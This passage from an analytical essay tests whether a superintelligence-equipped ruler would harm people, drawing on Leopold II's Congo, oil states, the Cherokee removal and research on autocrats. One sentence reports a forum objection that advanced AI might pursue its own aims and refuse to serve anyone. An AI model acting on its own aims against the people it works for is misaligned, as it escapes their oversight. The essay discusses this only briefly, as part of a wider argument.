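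Althaus and colleagues think such totals can also mislead as a guide to future harm. Technology has greatly reduced deaths from hunger and infectious disease since 1800, and they expect that trend to continue. As accidents and shortages disappear, a growing share of the remaining harm will be intentional. Even if mismanagement had killed ten people for every one killed by malice, a superintelligence that ended mismanagement would not limit future harm to the remaining eleventh, because it would also give a malicious ruler the means to reach everyone on a list like the one at Wannsee.

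## Forced rubber collection in Leopold II's Congo

The Congo Free State, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is the clearest of Herd's examples of greed. Leopold II, king of the Belgians, personally owned it from 1885 to 1908. Unlike Hitler's government, which killed people it could have used as workers, Leopold needed the people of the Congo alive to collect rubber, but his agents still caused death on a huge scale.

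### How the rubber system worked

Leopold persuaded the European powers to accept his claim to the Congo by promising to end the slave trade and to let people of every nation trade there. Running the territory cost more than it earned. In 1891 and 1892 he claimed its unfarmed land, and everything that grew there, for the state. The new pneumatic tyre was driving up demand for rubber, but Leopold had too few officials to collect the rubber, so he granted private companies concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over large areas. The biggest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, operated from 1892 to 1906, and Leopold held a majority stake in both.

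*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies got their rubber. One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and made each man deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, as a tax. The rubber came from wild vines, and men had to walk further as the nearest ones ran dry. Men around Baringa spent about ten of every fourteen days in the forest. Their villages also had to feed the post.

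A new post had 25 to 80 guards with rifles, and another 65 to 100 armed sentries lived in the villages. The companies recruited sentries from other parts of the Congo because outsiders were more willing to hurt the villagers. If a man delivered too little rubber, the sentries might whip him, jail him, kill him, or hold his family hostage until he delivered enough. They also jailed chiefs, including 44 around one post in July 1902. To save ammunition, the companies required a severed hand for every bullet used, which gave a soldier who had missed a reason to cut a hand from a living person. One survivor testified that sentries had shot their father over rubber, then cut off their mother's hands and, two days later, her head.

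The European agents earned more if their posts produced more. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) reports that Leopold also pressed his subordinates relentlessly to increase output. In November 1903 the state limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, far less than men around Baringa had been working. But the government in Brussels told its officials that revenue should keep rising, and the state had little means of enforcing the limit.

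Roes objects to histories that explain all this by one man's greed. Cotton growing in the Congo was later just as compulsory but much less violent. Rubber gatherers worked deep in the forest, where nobody could supervise them, and the state had few officials, so it copied the terror tactics of the slave traders in the east. Violence also grew when people resisted. After villagers at Inongo cut down rubber vines, a district commissioner, Jules Jacques, threatened to "exterminate them to the last man" if they did it again.

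### How many people died

The best-known estimate, which Lowes and Montero repeat, is that ten million people, about half of the population, died between 1880 and 1920. There was no census at the start of this period, so the initial population is unknown. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley put it at 27 million, but Kivilu (1974) notes that he extrapolated this figure from a sample of 806,300 people, about 3% of that total.

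In *The Ghost Still Haunts* (2023), Adam Hochschild and Bruce Gilley disagree about whether the Free State's population fell sharply. Hochschild, who wrote the best-known popular history of the Free State, cites a colonial government commission that thought the population had halved. He also cites the demographer Léon de Saint Moulin, who estimated a fall of at least a third and possibly a half. Gilley, a political scientist who defends European colonialism, replies that the population stayed at around eight to ten million from 1885 to 1908. He adds that the historian Jan Vansina, one of Hochschild's main authorities, later withdrew his claim of a 50% decline and blamed disease for most of the losses among the Kuba, whom he had studied.

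Gilley holds a minority view, and his description of the regime's abuses as "petty" is indefensible. But there are better reasons to doubt the figure of ten million. Sanderson, in *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité* (2000), finds that fear of depopulation recurs throughout Belgian colonial writing on the subject, which had no reliable data. The commission's claim that the population had halved is part of that literature. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, accepts that the Congo lost people between 1885 and 1940 but attributes this to infertility caused by disease, which would mean that many of the missing people were never born.

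If ten million people were left in 1920, a fall of a half would mean a loss of ten million, and a fall of a third would mean a loss of five million. The loss was probably in the millions, but no figure is very reliable.

Violence caused only a minority of the deaths. Hochschild estimates that tens of thousands of people were killed outright or died in rebellions. He attributes far more of the population loss to hunger, disease and a fall in births while men were in the forest and their wives were hostages. Epidemics of sleeping sickness and smallpox would have killed many people anyway, but Roes points out that forced labour made them deadlier, because people who had neglected their fields to meet a quota were hungry and exhausted when they fell ill. He adds that the population also fell sharply in some areas that the major epidemics did not reach.

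These deaths fit two of the seven sources of harm, greed and indifference. Leopold's government forced people to work for its own profit and accepted the hunger and disease that followed.

### Villages on either side of a concession border

Lowes and Montero measured how the concessions affected the places where they operated. Poor regions might have been poor before the companies arrived, so the researchers compared villages just inside the old borders of Abir and Anversoise with villages just outside. The government had drawn these borders along the edges of river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior. Both sides had similar rainfall, soil and disease risks, and the available records suggest that the societies there had also been similar.

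The researchers used household surveys from 2007 and 2014, a century after the companies left, and also interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the border of the Anversoise concession, about the villages their families came from.

| | Just inside the former concessions, compared with just outside |
|---|---|
| Schooling | 1.4 fewer years, where the average is about 5 |
| Household wealth | About 26% lower |
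| Children's height for their age | About 9 percentile points lower |
| Village chief chosen by election | 35 percentage points less likely |

Healthier or more able people moving out of the concessions could explain some of the gap, but Lowes and Montero calculate that a great many would have had to leave to explain all of it. They also made the same comparison at the edges of the country's other major river basins, and most of those gaps were smaller.

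The effect on chiefs may explain why the damage lasted. The companies killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce the quotas, and in some places officials gave medals to families they recognised as rulers. Chiefs inside the former concessions are still more likely than chiefs elsewhere to inherit their position, and they take responsibility for fewer services, such as maintaining roads and schools. People from the former concessions trust others more and are more willing to share income, perhaps because their grandparents could rely only on each other.

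The villages outside the concessions were also under Leopold's rule and had to supply labour and food. The comparison therefore measures only the harm the concessions added, which is less than the total harm his regime did.

### One king and two countries

Cousin_it argues against Herd that abuse depends mostly on how much power a ruler has over people, because Leopold was good to Belgians in the same years that he was horrible to the Congolese. Herd blames the rubber trade, which would be worthless to a ruler whose machines could make anything.

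Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, attributes the same contrast to the size of Leopold's winning coalition, the group whose support he needed to stay in power. Leopold twice removed a Belgian cabinet because he disliked its policies, but he still needed broad public support in Belgium. In the Congo he needed the support of only a few people. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because the same man ruled both countries at once, so his character cannot explain the difference.

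Racism could explain why Leopold treated Belgians better than Congolese, since he might have cared about Belgians and not about Africans. Bueno de Mesquita responds that Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator from 1965 to 1997, also relied on a small coalition and looted the state. This shows that a ruler can plunder people of his own race, but not that racism made no difference under Leopold. Roes finds that the Free State's officials and courts excused violence against Africans that nobody would have accepted in Europe. The weight a ruler gives to suffering, *w* in the earlier inequality, may have been much lower for Congolese than for Belgians.

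The comparison between Leopold's rule in Belgium and in the Congo also has two weaknesses. Belgium had a parliament and ministers, so its good policies are weak evidence of what Leopold himself wanted for Belgians. The two countries also differed both in how many supporters he needed and in how much he could gain by force, which makes it hard to separate the effects of power from those of profit. Changes within the Congo separate these effects better.

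| Place and time | Who could overrule Leopold or his officials | Rubber profits | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium under Leopold | Parliament | None | Constitutional government |
| Congo, 1885–1890 | Nobody in the Congo | Small | Some plunder and forced labour, but mostly trading posts that worked through African networks |
| Abir and Anversoise, 1892–1905 | Nobody in the Congo | Very large | Quotas, hostages and killings |
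| Abir and Anversoise, 1906 | Nobody in the Congo | Almost none, because the vines were nearly exhausted | The companies left |
| Parts of Kasai and Lomami after 1908 | The Belgian parliament | Some | Forced collection continued for a time |

The Congolese had no legal means of removing Leopold before 1908, but the rubber terror began when rubber became profitable and ended in some places when the vines ran out. This timing favours Herd, though not conclusively, because the state's army and network of posts also grew in the 1890s, and criticism in Europe helped drive the companies out.

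Cousin_it is still right that power mattered. Leopold could not have held Belgian families hostage, however much he might have earned from it. Forced rubber collection in the Congo depended on both his desire for profit and his unchecked power, so by the counterfactual test each accounts for nearly all of the rubber deaths.

Neither of them can point to a period when Leopold had total power and nothing to gain from the Congolese. The closest evidence is how he used money he did not need.

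### What Leopold did once he was rich

A shortage of money explains some of the early brutality. The Free State ran deficits and depended largely on Leopold's own fortune, and until 1890 an international treaty stopped it from taxing imports. But Leopold kept demanding more after 1895, when rubber revenue improved the state's finances, and even around 1900, when the state had sizeable surpluses. If need had been the main cause, the pressure on villages should have eased as the finances improved.

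Roes reports that Leopold set aside large sums for his own projects while the administration in the Congo was short of money. He had already paid for expensive expeditions towards the Nile, where he hoped to extend his empire, and he built grand buildings in Belgium. When he died in 1909, he was building a school to train colonial officials.

Leopold apparently never felt he had enough. One man can enjoy only so much comfort, but there was always another monument to build or territory to claim. Herd could fairly reply that Leopold was merely rich, so another tonne of rubber still bought something he wanted. A superintelligence could build every monument at no expense to him, but it could not give him the upper Nile without imposing his rule on the people who lived there. Some of what Leopold wanted was power over other people, and no amount of production can supply that without subjecting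 them to it.

His surpluses are also evidence of how little goodwill he had. Sleeping sickness was killing people along the state's transport routes, and he could have paid for more doctors without giving up much, but medical services stayed rudimentary. In a later popular account, Bueno de Mesquita writes that virtually nothing went into improving conditions in the Congo. Leopold's *w* for the Congolese must have been very low, though not necessarily zero, because even a cheap clinic would have cost him something.

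### Which constraints mattered

Better information would probably not have changed Leopold's decisions. Missionaries, travellers and former officials had publicly described the atrocities. The three judges he appointed to investigate in 1904 confirmed much of these accounts and noted the fall in population. Leopold let their report appear in 1905 but, according to Hochschild, suppressed the witnesses' testimony. The state's own handbook included instructions for taking hostages. He may not have known how many people were dying, since officials rarely recorded the deaths from punitive raids. But he knew enough to stop the abuses, and he protected the system instead.

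Leopold was not especially incompetent by his own standards. Overharvesting ruined the vines, but he had reason to hurry because new plantations abroad were about to end the Congo's near-monopoly on natural rubber. A better manager might have spared the vines and kept the quotas going longer.

Agents took hostages partly because they could not watch the men collecting rubber in the forest. A superintelligence that could watch everyone would need less terror to enforce a quota, but it would also make forced labour almost impossible to escape. It would at least replace the men who ran the posts, some of whom were far more violent than they were ordered or paid to be. Hochschild writes that the troops of one official, Léon Fiévez, brought him 1,308 severed hands in a single day.

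Free rubber would have changed the most, which strongly supports Herd. If machines had also carried Leopold's goods and supplied his posts with food, he would have had little reason to force anyone to work. Roes leans towards the historian Vincent Viaene's view that the colony was essentially a political project, which rubber helped to pay for, though popular accounts usually say that Leopold wanted the Congo for the money. If Viaene is right, a Leopold with unlimited wealth might still have fought wars of conquest against people who refused to be his subjects.

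### How the system ended

European traders, whom the state had shut out of the rubber districts, were among the first to protest. Missionaries and former officials then supplied evidence of atrocities, and many Congolese testified to missionaries, judges and the king's commission. In Britain, the Congo Reform Association, founded in 1904, showed photographs of mutilated people at public lectures. After the commission's report, the Free State's mismanagement became an issue in Belgian politics too. Belgium annexed the territory in 1908, under heavy foreign pressure, and its parliament took control. Leopold had carried on after learning of the atrocities himself, and he lost the colony because the public learned of them.

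Annexation did not free the Congolese from forced labour. Between 1908 and 1910 Belgium began to replace the labour tax with cash taxes, but Roes finds little evidence that life changed abruptly, and the Congolese still had no say in who governed them. According to Hochschild, conditions began to improve only around 1920, when Belgian officials realised that they would soon have no workers left.

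## Oil-rich rulers who do not depend on their people

Belgian officials in the Congo worried about running out of workers, but a ruler who lives on oil does not need to. A few thousand people, many of them foreigners, can pump enough oil to pay for the palace, the army and the police, and the ruler would lose little if everyone else stopped working. Oil-rich rulers are the closest historical match to the ruler in Herd, whose machines would do all the work. Some have given their citizens free hospital care and houses, while others have left them without clean water.

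### How oil changes a ruler's incentives

A rentier state gets most of its income from foreign payments for something like oil, which sells for far more than it costs to extract. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government that doesn't need taxes depends less on its citizens and has more money to bribe or coerce its opponents.

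Suppose that a ruler takes a fifth of everyone's income in tax. Schooling a child costs 10 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by 100, so the ruler gets back 20 and makes a profit, even if he cares nothing for children. A ruler who lives on oil and collects no taxes gets nothing back. More generally, a ruler pays for a school when

*r* + *s* + *w* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is the revenue it brings him, *s* is the safety it brings him, *b* is the benefit to his people, *w* is the weight he gives their welfare, as before, and *c* is the cost. Oil removes *r* but makes *c* easier to afford. The value of *s* can be positive, because grateful people are less likely to revolt, or negative, because educated people are better at organising. A superintelligence would take *r* and *s* to zero and bring *c* close to zero too, leaving only *w* × *b*.

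### Oil and the survival of dictatorships

Research on the political effects of oil has focused most on whether dictatorships last. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable, increases corruption, and helps to start civil wars in poor and middle-income countries. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Until 1979, dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies, but afterwards those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross argues that this changed because most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their oil industries by then, so the money went to the rulers instead of foreign companies.

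Critics doubt that oil makes countries less democratic. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found that a rise in oil income did not have this effect. Ross replies that a brief windfall may do little even if decades of high income do a lot, and that Haber and Menaldo's data, which start in 1800, mix the years before and after nationalisation. Another possibility is that badly governed countries pump more oil, which would exaggerate oil's apparent effect. Ross thinks the bias runs the other way, because oil companies avoid unstable dictatorships, so less oil is recorded there.

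Smith and Waldner accept that oil has effects, but think researchers have mistaken the history of one region for a general law. Mexico and Indonesia both produced a lot of oil and became democracies. Smith and Waldner find that any oil curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears from their results when they correct for survivorship bias, which arises when a sample includes only the cases that lasted.

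Even Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, notes considerable disagreement about how oil causes the problems that most studies report. But how a dictator treats people matters more to Herd's argument than whether oil keeps him in power.

### Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Most studies find that countries with more oil money have worse health and schooling. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) points out that many of these studies are flawed because they compare oil states with other countries of the same income, when oil itself raises income. They therefore compare a country that was very poor until it struck oil with countries that grew rich over generations by educating their workers. The few studies that avoid this problem find that oil improves health and schooling on average.

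Countries vary enormously around the average. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, a small country on the west coast of Africa, both earned slightly over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until his death in 2020, and Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. The 1971 figures below come from Eibl and Hertog, and the others from UNICEF's country profiles *Equatorial Guinea* and *Oman*.

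| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 1990 | 39 | 177 |
| 2010 | 12 | 109 |
| 2024 | 10 | 68 |

The table is a little unfair to Obiang, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea did not produce much until 1996. Comparing each country's early decades of oil production is fairer. Child mortality fell by 85% in Oman between 1971 and 1995, and by 54% in Equatorial Guinea between 1996 and 2020. Oman still did far better, even though vaccines and malaria treatment had improved by the time Equatorial Guinea had money to buy them.

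Oil and gas provided over 80% of Equatorial Guinea's government revenue in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update* (2025). More than half the population lives in poverty. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* overview reports that 24% of people have no electricity and 32% have no piped water, despite heavy spending on infrastructure. Some of this went on a new capital city in the rainforest. French courts have convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of laundering embezzled money, and confiscated his Paris mansion.

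About 3,700 children under five died in Equatorial Guinea in 2024. At Oman's death rate, the number would have been under 600. Many ways to prevent such deaths are cheap, but only 23% of young children slept under a treated mosquito net, and only 40% of those with diarrhoea received rehydration salts. Bad administration, which a superintelligence could correct, probably explains part of this. But Obiang has had oil money to buy mosquito nets for three decades, so his *w* is probably very low.

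### Qatar and Kuwait

The richest Gulf states are harder to compare with Equatorial Guinea, because Qatar's income per head is more than ten times as high. According to WHO's *Country Brief Qatar*, 7 of every 1,000 children born in Qatar in 2018 died before the age of five, compared with 83 in Equatorial Guinea. In Qatar, 99% of children receive two doses of measles vaccine, according to UNICEF's *Data Factsheet* (2024), compared with 53% in Equatorial Guinea. By the World Bank's count, 5 of every 1,000 newborns die in Kuwait and 26 in Equatorial Guinea. UNICEF has no figures on how many children in Equatorial Guinea attend or finish primary school. In Qatar, few children were out of primary school in 2012, the last year the country reported figures.

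None of these governments publishes a count of political prisoners, so nobody can compare the numbers properly. In 2019 a court in Equatorial Guinea sentenced more than 100 people over an alleged coup attempt, some of them to over 90 years. The Gulf states jail critics too. In 2012 a Qatari court sentenced the poet Mohammed al-Ajami to life in prison for his verses. A higher court cut the sentence to 15 years, and the emir pardoned him in 2016. Oil money seems to have improved Qataris' health much more than their freedom.

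Only about one in ten of Qatar's residents is a citizen. Citizens get free health care and schooling, secure government jobs, and help with land and housing. Most of the others are migrant workers, many from South Asia, who built the country's roads and stadiums. Until 2020 they usually needed their employer's permission to change jobs. In 2021 Qatar introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about 275 dollars, plus food and housing. Low-paid workers cannot bring their families, so Qatar's very low child mortality rate leaves out their children, who live in countries such as Nepal and Bangladesh.

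Five South Asian governments recorded more than 6,700 deaths among their citizens in Qatar between 2010 and 2020. The total includes every cause of death in a population of well over a million, so it doesn't show how many people died from their work. Qatar's government could have found out, but it chose to remain ignorant, often recording the deaths of young labourers as heart failure or "natural causes" without an autopsy.

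If machines supplied free labour, this exploitation would end, as Herd would expect, because nobody would need migrants to pour concrete in the heat. But the migrants would also lose the wages they came for. Qatar's rulers have been generous to their 300,000 or so citizens, but much less so to the more than two million other people they govern. Leopold's treatment of Belgians and Congolese differed in a similar way, but in Qatar the difference has persisted despite abundant money.

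Rulers can also change who counts as a citizen. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, and his government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their nationality, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. A ruler's generosity to citizens therefore gives them little protection if he can revoke their citizenship.

### Why some rulers share the money

Population is the easiest to rule out of several possible explanations for the difference between Equatorial Guinea and the Gulf. Oil money goes further when fewer citizens share it, which helps to explain Qatar, but Equatorial Guinea has fewer than two million people and Oman has more than five million.

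The size of the winning coalition is a better explanation, but it doesn't account for Qaboos. Obiang relies on relatives and people from his home district, and Moroccan soldiers guarded him for years after his coup, so he has few people to pay. Qaboos also needed only a small group, including his British backers, but he still built schools.

Eibl and Hertog think that fear of a mass revolt decides whether oil-rich rulers share the money. They argue that rulers normally keep it, but spend it on the public when an organised movement with popular support threatens to take over the central government. A plot by generals does not have this effect, because the ruler can buy off generals directly. Nor does a separatist rebellion, because better public services seldom satisfy people who want their own country. Obiang's known challengers have mostly been plotters, including a group of foreign mercenaries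 in 2004.

They tested the idea on countries around the world, using experts' ratings of how much danger such movements posed to each government. They used trends in countries without serious threats to estimate how schooling and health care would have developed in the threatened countries without the threat. In the 15 years after a threat began, oil-rich countries had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than expected, and access to health care and education was more equal. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. They found no consistent improvement where the rebels were separatists or where the country had little oil. The method cannot fully rule out the possibility that movements were more likely to form where schooling was about to expand anyway.

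A ruler who decides to buy off the public may also have to spend heavily. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it.

Oman is a closer test of the explanation, because two successive rulers faced the same rebellion with the same oil. Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, hated debt and distrusted education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 he gave 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. By then, Marxist rebels in the south were recruiting among people angry that oil had brought them nothing. In July 1970, after a second group attacked the army in the north, Qaboos overthrew his father with British help. Within days he ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of schools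 rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

Fear was clearly one of Qaboos's motives, since confidential British reports record him linking development to the stability of his rule. But Said faced the same danger and did the opposite, so fear alone does not determine a ruler's choices. Qaboos thought schools would prevent a revolution, while Said thought they would cause one. Said was wrong by his own standards, because he lost his throne. An AI adviser in 1968 could have told him that building hospitals would help him keep it, but an AI that guaranteed his throne would have removed that reason to build them.

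Child mortality in Oman kept falling long after Qaboos defeated the rebels in 1976. He may have wanted his people to live well. Eibl and Hertog offer a less flattering explanation, that cutting popular services gives a new opposition something to organise around. Both may be true, but a ruler with no opposition to worry about would have only goodwill as a reason to keep providing those services.

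### The Intelligence Curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this reasoning to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their power. Once AI does most work more cheaply than humans, the first reason disappears. Governments will tax AI companies instead of workers, as Norway and Saudi Arabia collect money from oil, and will have little financial reason to pay for schools or benefits. Parents may still want human teachers, but that won't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund the school.

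Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and army, and AI could replace them too. Revolt forced Oman's rulers to be generous, but they don't think it will force AI-rich autocrats to do the same. A government that makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later. They also expect AI to detect almost any conspiracy, and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Their model is Norway, which has a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

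Some readers of the series on the forum LessWrong objected that AI might not behave like a resource, because a sufficiently advanced AI could have its own aims and refuse to serve anybody. The reply was that the comparison concerns the incentives AI creates for people, so AI need not resemble oil in other ways. Herd assumes an obedient AI, so this objection does not help him.

For Herd's purposes, Drago and Laine's weakest assumption is that powerful actors do not care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". That assumption sets *w* to zero, which Herd thinks is rare. Much of the pressure in *The Intelligence Curse* also comes from competition. A country that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. Herd's ruler has no competitors, so could support everyone without that risk. The essays are therefore more convincing about a world of rival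 AI powers than about a single secure ruler. People under such a ruler would still depend on what Drago and Laine call "benevolent charity".

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil-rich rulers can still fall. The Shah of Iran had a large army and a huge oil income, but in late 1978 his oil workers went on strike, exports collapsed, and within months he had fled the country. Muammar Gaddafi ruled oil-rich Libya for 42 years before rebels killed him in 2011. The danger of being overthrown makes some rulers generous. Three days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president in January 2011, Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about 3,500 dollars) and free basic food for every citizen, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. The danger also makes rulers jail critics and spend on soldiers. Qaboos of Oman devoted 45% of his budget to defence and security in 1975. Removing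 the danger would end a motive for both repression and generosity, and we cannot tell from the history of oil states which effect would be larger.

Oil also runs out. Equatorial Guinea's government revenue fell 15% in 2024, mostly because it earned less from oil and gas exports, and the World Bank stresses that the country needs other sources of income. A ruler who expects the oil to run out has a reason to educate people so that they can earn money afterwards. Drago and Laine note that Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women while moving its economy away from oil. But a ruler who expects the money to end may also hurry to steal it. A ruler with limitless wealth would face neither pressure.

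Finally, an oil state needs foreigners to buy its oil, and its rulers usually care what those foreigners think. Qatar changed its labour laws after years of criticism over its preparations for the 2022 football World Cup. A ruler who controlled the whole world would face no such pressure from abroad.

### The removal of the Cherokee

Neglect leaves people free to look after themselves. Poor families in Equatorial Guinea can farm and trade with one another while Obiang ignores them, but only as long as he does not want the land they live on. Cousin_it gives Native Americans as an example of what can happen when a ruler does want the land, since the early United States wanted their land but not their labour.

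In 1835 a federal census counted 16,542 Cherokee in the southeastern United States. They had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. White settlers wanted their land for cotton, and prospectors had found gold on it. Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery in 1832, before the Cherokee had agreed to give it up. That year the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it.

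In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's approval, signed a treaty giving up all the Cherokee Nation's land in the east for five million dollars and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The elected chief sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000 signatures, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 some 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began forcing the Cherokee into camps, then made them travel west, many on foot for about 1,300 kilometres. The usual estimate is that 4,000 died, roughly a quarter of the nation, mostly from disease, cold and hunger.

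The same cotton planters paid high prices for enslaved Black workers and used force to stop them from leaving. Needing people's labour gave the planters a reason to keep them alive, but not to treat them well. The planters had no use for Cherokee labour, so they wanted the Cherokee gone.

Herd rightly calls this greed, although the United States was not short of land. The government owned hundreds of millions of unsold acres. Settlers wanted these acres because they were fertile and close by, and unlike the Cherokee, they had votes that counted. Better information would have made little difference, because opponents of removal had described its cruelty in Congress and the newspapers for years. Jackson also presented removal as a kindness, telling Congress that it might save the Cherokee from dying out.

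A superintelligence could make cotton and gold worthless, which would have removed most of the settlers' reasons for wanting the land. But it could not make more of a particular valley, so a ruler who wanted that valley for a palace, a forest or a machine would still have to choose between his plan and the people living there. Many Americans did care about the people the settlers displaced. The House of Representatives passed the 1830 law authorising removal by 102 votes to 97, so it would have failed if three supporters had voted against it.

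## Competent and well-informed autocrats

Oil gave some rulers the wealth that Herd's ruler would have, but not the good judgement. Other rulers were capable or had expert advice, and nobody could stop them. If incompetence and ignorance cause most suffering under dictators, people should have suffered much less under these rulers, and often they did. In China, extreme poverty almost disappeared after 1978 under a party that kept its monopoly on power. But the same party, advised by skilled mathematicians, limited most urban couples to one child and made millions of women have abortions or sterilisations.

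### Able and less able monarchs

It is hard to tell how much a king's ability helps his country, because kings look more able when their countries are thriving. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, got around this problem by studying inbreeding among European royalty. Kings inherited their thrones regardless of ability, and their families married relatives for centuries without knowing that this could damage their children's minds. How inbred a king was therefore depended on his ancestors, not on how his country was doing.

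The coefficient of inbreeding measures how closely related someone's parents are. It is normally 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece. Carlos II of Spain had such parents, but his coefficient was 25.4%, about the same as for the child of a brother and sister, because his ancestors had also married relatives for generations. Nobody at the time could have worked out how much those earlier marriages added.

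Ottinger and Voigtländer collected data on 339 monarchs who ruled 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. They used inbreeding to predict each monarch's mental ability, then checked whether states did better under monarchs with higher predicted ability.

| | One standard deviation more inbreeding | One standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| Overall state performance, as historians rated it | 0.25 standard deviations lower | 0.8 standard deviations higher |
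| Territory | 5% less | 16% more |
| Urban population | 4% less | 14% more |

Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century historian, rated both ability and overall performance, and he might have let one judgement influence the other. But Woods believed that marriage within successful families produced better rulers, so his prejudice should have masked the effect. Ottinger and Voigtländer also found the effect using only the hidden part of the inbreeding, which no king could have chosen for political reasons.

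This is good evidence for premise 2. More capable monarchs tended to improve their states' finances, trade, law and order, and general living conditions. They took part in fewer international wars. Where parliaments limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference, so a superintelligence might matter most to a ruler nobody could overrule.

But abler monarchs also won more of their battles and took territory from other rulers. Frederick the Great of Prussia restricted judicial torture within days of taking the throne in 1740. That December he invaded Silesia, a rich Austrian province. He admitted in a letter that he had been tempted by glory and the prospect of seeing his name in newspapers and history books. His intelligence did not lessen this desire, and it helped him win. The wars that followed lasted, with breaks, until 1763, and the last of them may have killed a tenth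 of Prussia's people.

### Whether good growth means a good dictator

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests whether modern leaders affect economic growth by studying deaths in office from illness or accident, whose timing is unrelated to the economy. It compares growth over three to seven years before and after 57 such deaths (Kellogg Insight, *Do Leaders Matter?*). Growth changed more than it normally would, mainly when the dead leader was an autocrat with few constraints. The test detects change in either direction, so it can't show whether these autocrats had been good or bad for growth. An earlier draft (Jones and Olken, 2004) reported that growth tended to improve after an autocrat died.

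William Easterly, an economist at New York University, thinks people give autocrats far too much credit for growth. Growth rates vary more under autocracy than under democracy, which might mean that some autocrats are very good and others very bad. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly 2011) offers two other explanations. Autocratic systems might differ from one another more than their leaders do, or democracies might be better at absorbing non-political shocks such as droughts. Easterly also finds that growth varies much more within one leader's time in office than between leaders. If the leader's quality were the main cause, growth should stay fairly steady until he left.

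In a later paper, Easterly and Pennings, in *Shrinking dictators*, borrow a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers from their pupils' results. A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose that leaders' own contributions to annual growth have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while luck moves a leader's average growth rate by 2. If a country grows 5 points faster than normal under one dictator, the best estimate of his contribution is

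5 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 1 point

and luck probably accounts for the other 4. Easterly and Pennings conclude that growth during a leader's tenure reveals little about what the leader contributed.

A blog post, *Against Benevolent Dictators* (2019), cites a study by Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali of 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Autocrats with unusually good growth were only as common as chance would predict, while those with unusually bad growth were more common than chance would predict, so dictators seem to have harmed economies more often than they improved them. Herd would expect roughly this from rulers who lacked good advice, but it leaves few clear examples of what a well-advised autocrat would do.

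Growth is also a narrow measure of how a government treats people. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci and colleagues, 2025) uses wider measures of development to score governments on what it calls long-term benevolence. At every threshold it sets, the share of democracies that pass is at least as large as the share of autocracies. Millemaci and colleagues think the fast growth of some autocracies probably came from the regimes' self-interest, not from unusually kind leaders.

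The number of people who share power also matters. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) finds that autocracies dominated by one person grow more slowly than democracies, while those with working institutions do about as well as democracies. The personal regimes suffer from some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. Herd's ruler would be the most personal dictator possible. An AI could run the factories and clinics without private investors, so growth might not be slow, but the research gives no reason to expect the ruler to care more about public services.

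### China after 1978

The strongest evidence for Herd is what happened in China after Mao. Anhui province had suffered worst in the famine of 1958–1962. In late 1978, eighteen farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui, secretly divided up their collective's land. Each family would deliver its share of the state quota and keep the rest of its crop. The farmers knew they were risking prison, so they promised to raise the children of anyone arrested. Their next harvest was far bigger, and the provincial party chief, Wan Li, let them carry on. The central government allowed household farming in poor areas in 1980, and it had spread to nearly every village by the end of 1983.

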